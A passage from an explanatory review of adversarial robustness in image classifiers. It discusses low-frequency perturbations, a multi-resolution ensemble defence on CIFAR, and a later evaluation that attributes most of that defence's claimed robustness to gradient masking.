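Removing the high frequencies clearly weakened the attack, which gives some support to the third premise. But the coarsest perturbations still caused errors. The network misclassified 12.9% of the images without any attack, and the success rates seem to count those images as successes. If so, perturbations of at most one and a half cycles across the image, which are broad changes in shading, doubled the number of errors. A blur of σ = 2, the strongest in Raj and colleagues' CIFAR-10 schedule, leaves 84% of the amplitude at one and a half cycles. Training on images blurred this way should therefore do little to make a network ignore these perturbations.

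Coarse perturbations are easier to see. At 16/255, people notice them but still recognise the object. Sharma and colleagues therefore suggest that relying on low frequencies might be enough to protect a network from perturbations that people can't see, without the extra computation of adversarial training. Shao and colleagues' later experiments count against this, since the networks they trained to rely on low frequencies became at best slightly more robust.

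Adversarial training seems to make networks rely more on coarse patterns. Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations that still fool a network after such training are coarser, and *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports a similar result for an ImageNet network. Jang and Tong cite another study in which adversarial training made CNNs prefer lower spatial frequencies.

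### Several resolutions at test time

Networks can lose the ability to use blurred images once training moves on to sharp ones. One way to avoid this is to give the network low-resolution copies of every image in both training and testing. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence shrinks each 32-pixel CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges the copies again, and feeds them to the network together with the full-resolution version. It also adds random noise, a small shift, and slight changes in contrast and colour to each version. The human eye inspired the design, because it makes constant small movements and sees less detail away from the centre of gaze.

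The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that an attack on the final answer leaves most earlier layers unaffected, so those layers still represent a dog even when the image has been altered to make the network answer "car". The researchers attached a classifier to each layer and combined the scores with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales them so that no layer or category dominates. For each category, it then takes, for example, the third-highest score across the layers. An attacker therefore has to fool several layers at once.

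One study reported large gains without any adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a network that takes each image at several resolutions kept 41.4% accuracy against perturbations of size 8/255. Combining predictions from its layers raised this to 53.1%, and combining three such networks raised it to 71.9%, close to the best adversarially trained network. The study used only 128 test images, so the last figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

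Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that most of this robustness came from gradient masking. The table compares the claims with the later measurements, all at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Network and test | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best version without adversarial training, as claimed | 71.9 | 48.2 |
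| Single network from the released code, AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| The same network, adapted attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Stronger network, Fort's own adapted attack | not given | over 20 |
| Best adversarially trained network, August 2024 | 73.7 | 42.7 |

A simple check would have revealed the problem. It involves retraining the last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial perturbation nearby, then running the original attack. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failure against the real defence was weak evidence of robustness.

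To adapt their attack, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed perturbations for that easier-to-attack network, and applied them to the real defence. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.0% to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. The figure of 10.9% comes from combining this attack with another. They needed no new techniques, and they note that among defences without a mathematical guarantee, only those based on adversarial training have held up.

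The first version of their report wrongly stated that accuracy fell almost to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the mistake to how the attack ran in rounds. Each round started from the previous round's attacked image and measured the 8/255 limit from there instead of from the original. After four rounds the perturbation reached about 30/255, and 20 rounds could take it to 160/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, in which the attacked images are saved and a separate program checks them.

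Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence within the proper limit and measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a result he calls preliminary. Even if that figure holds, it is about half the accuracy of the best adversarially trained network at the time.

Coarse perturbations help explain why using several resolutions protects so little. An attacker has to fool the network at every resolution, and a coarse perturbation can act on all of them at once. If it has the same sign across each block of 8 × 8 pixels, it survives the averaging that produces the 4-pixel copy and also appears in the three sharper copies.

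Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argued for their defence on the grounds that successful attacks on it often look meaningful to people. When they altered images to make the network classify them as a particular object, recognisable features of that object appeared. They proposed that a network will be robust if attacks on it look meaningful. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues' results contradict this, because the network produced such images and was still easy to fool. The recognisable images that Jeon and colleagues obtained from blur-trained networks therefore do not by themselves show that those networks are robust.

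Fort instead concludes from these images that the test itself may be unfair. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked photographs and a short list of possible answers. Most people made the same mistakes as the network, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If a perturbation changes what people see, it seems wrong to count the network's answer as an error. But two chosen photographs can't show how often this happens, and Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that many of their own successful perturbations did not look like anything. The objection also applies to adversarially trained networks, which still score much higher against perturbations of the same size.
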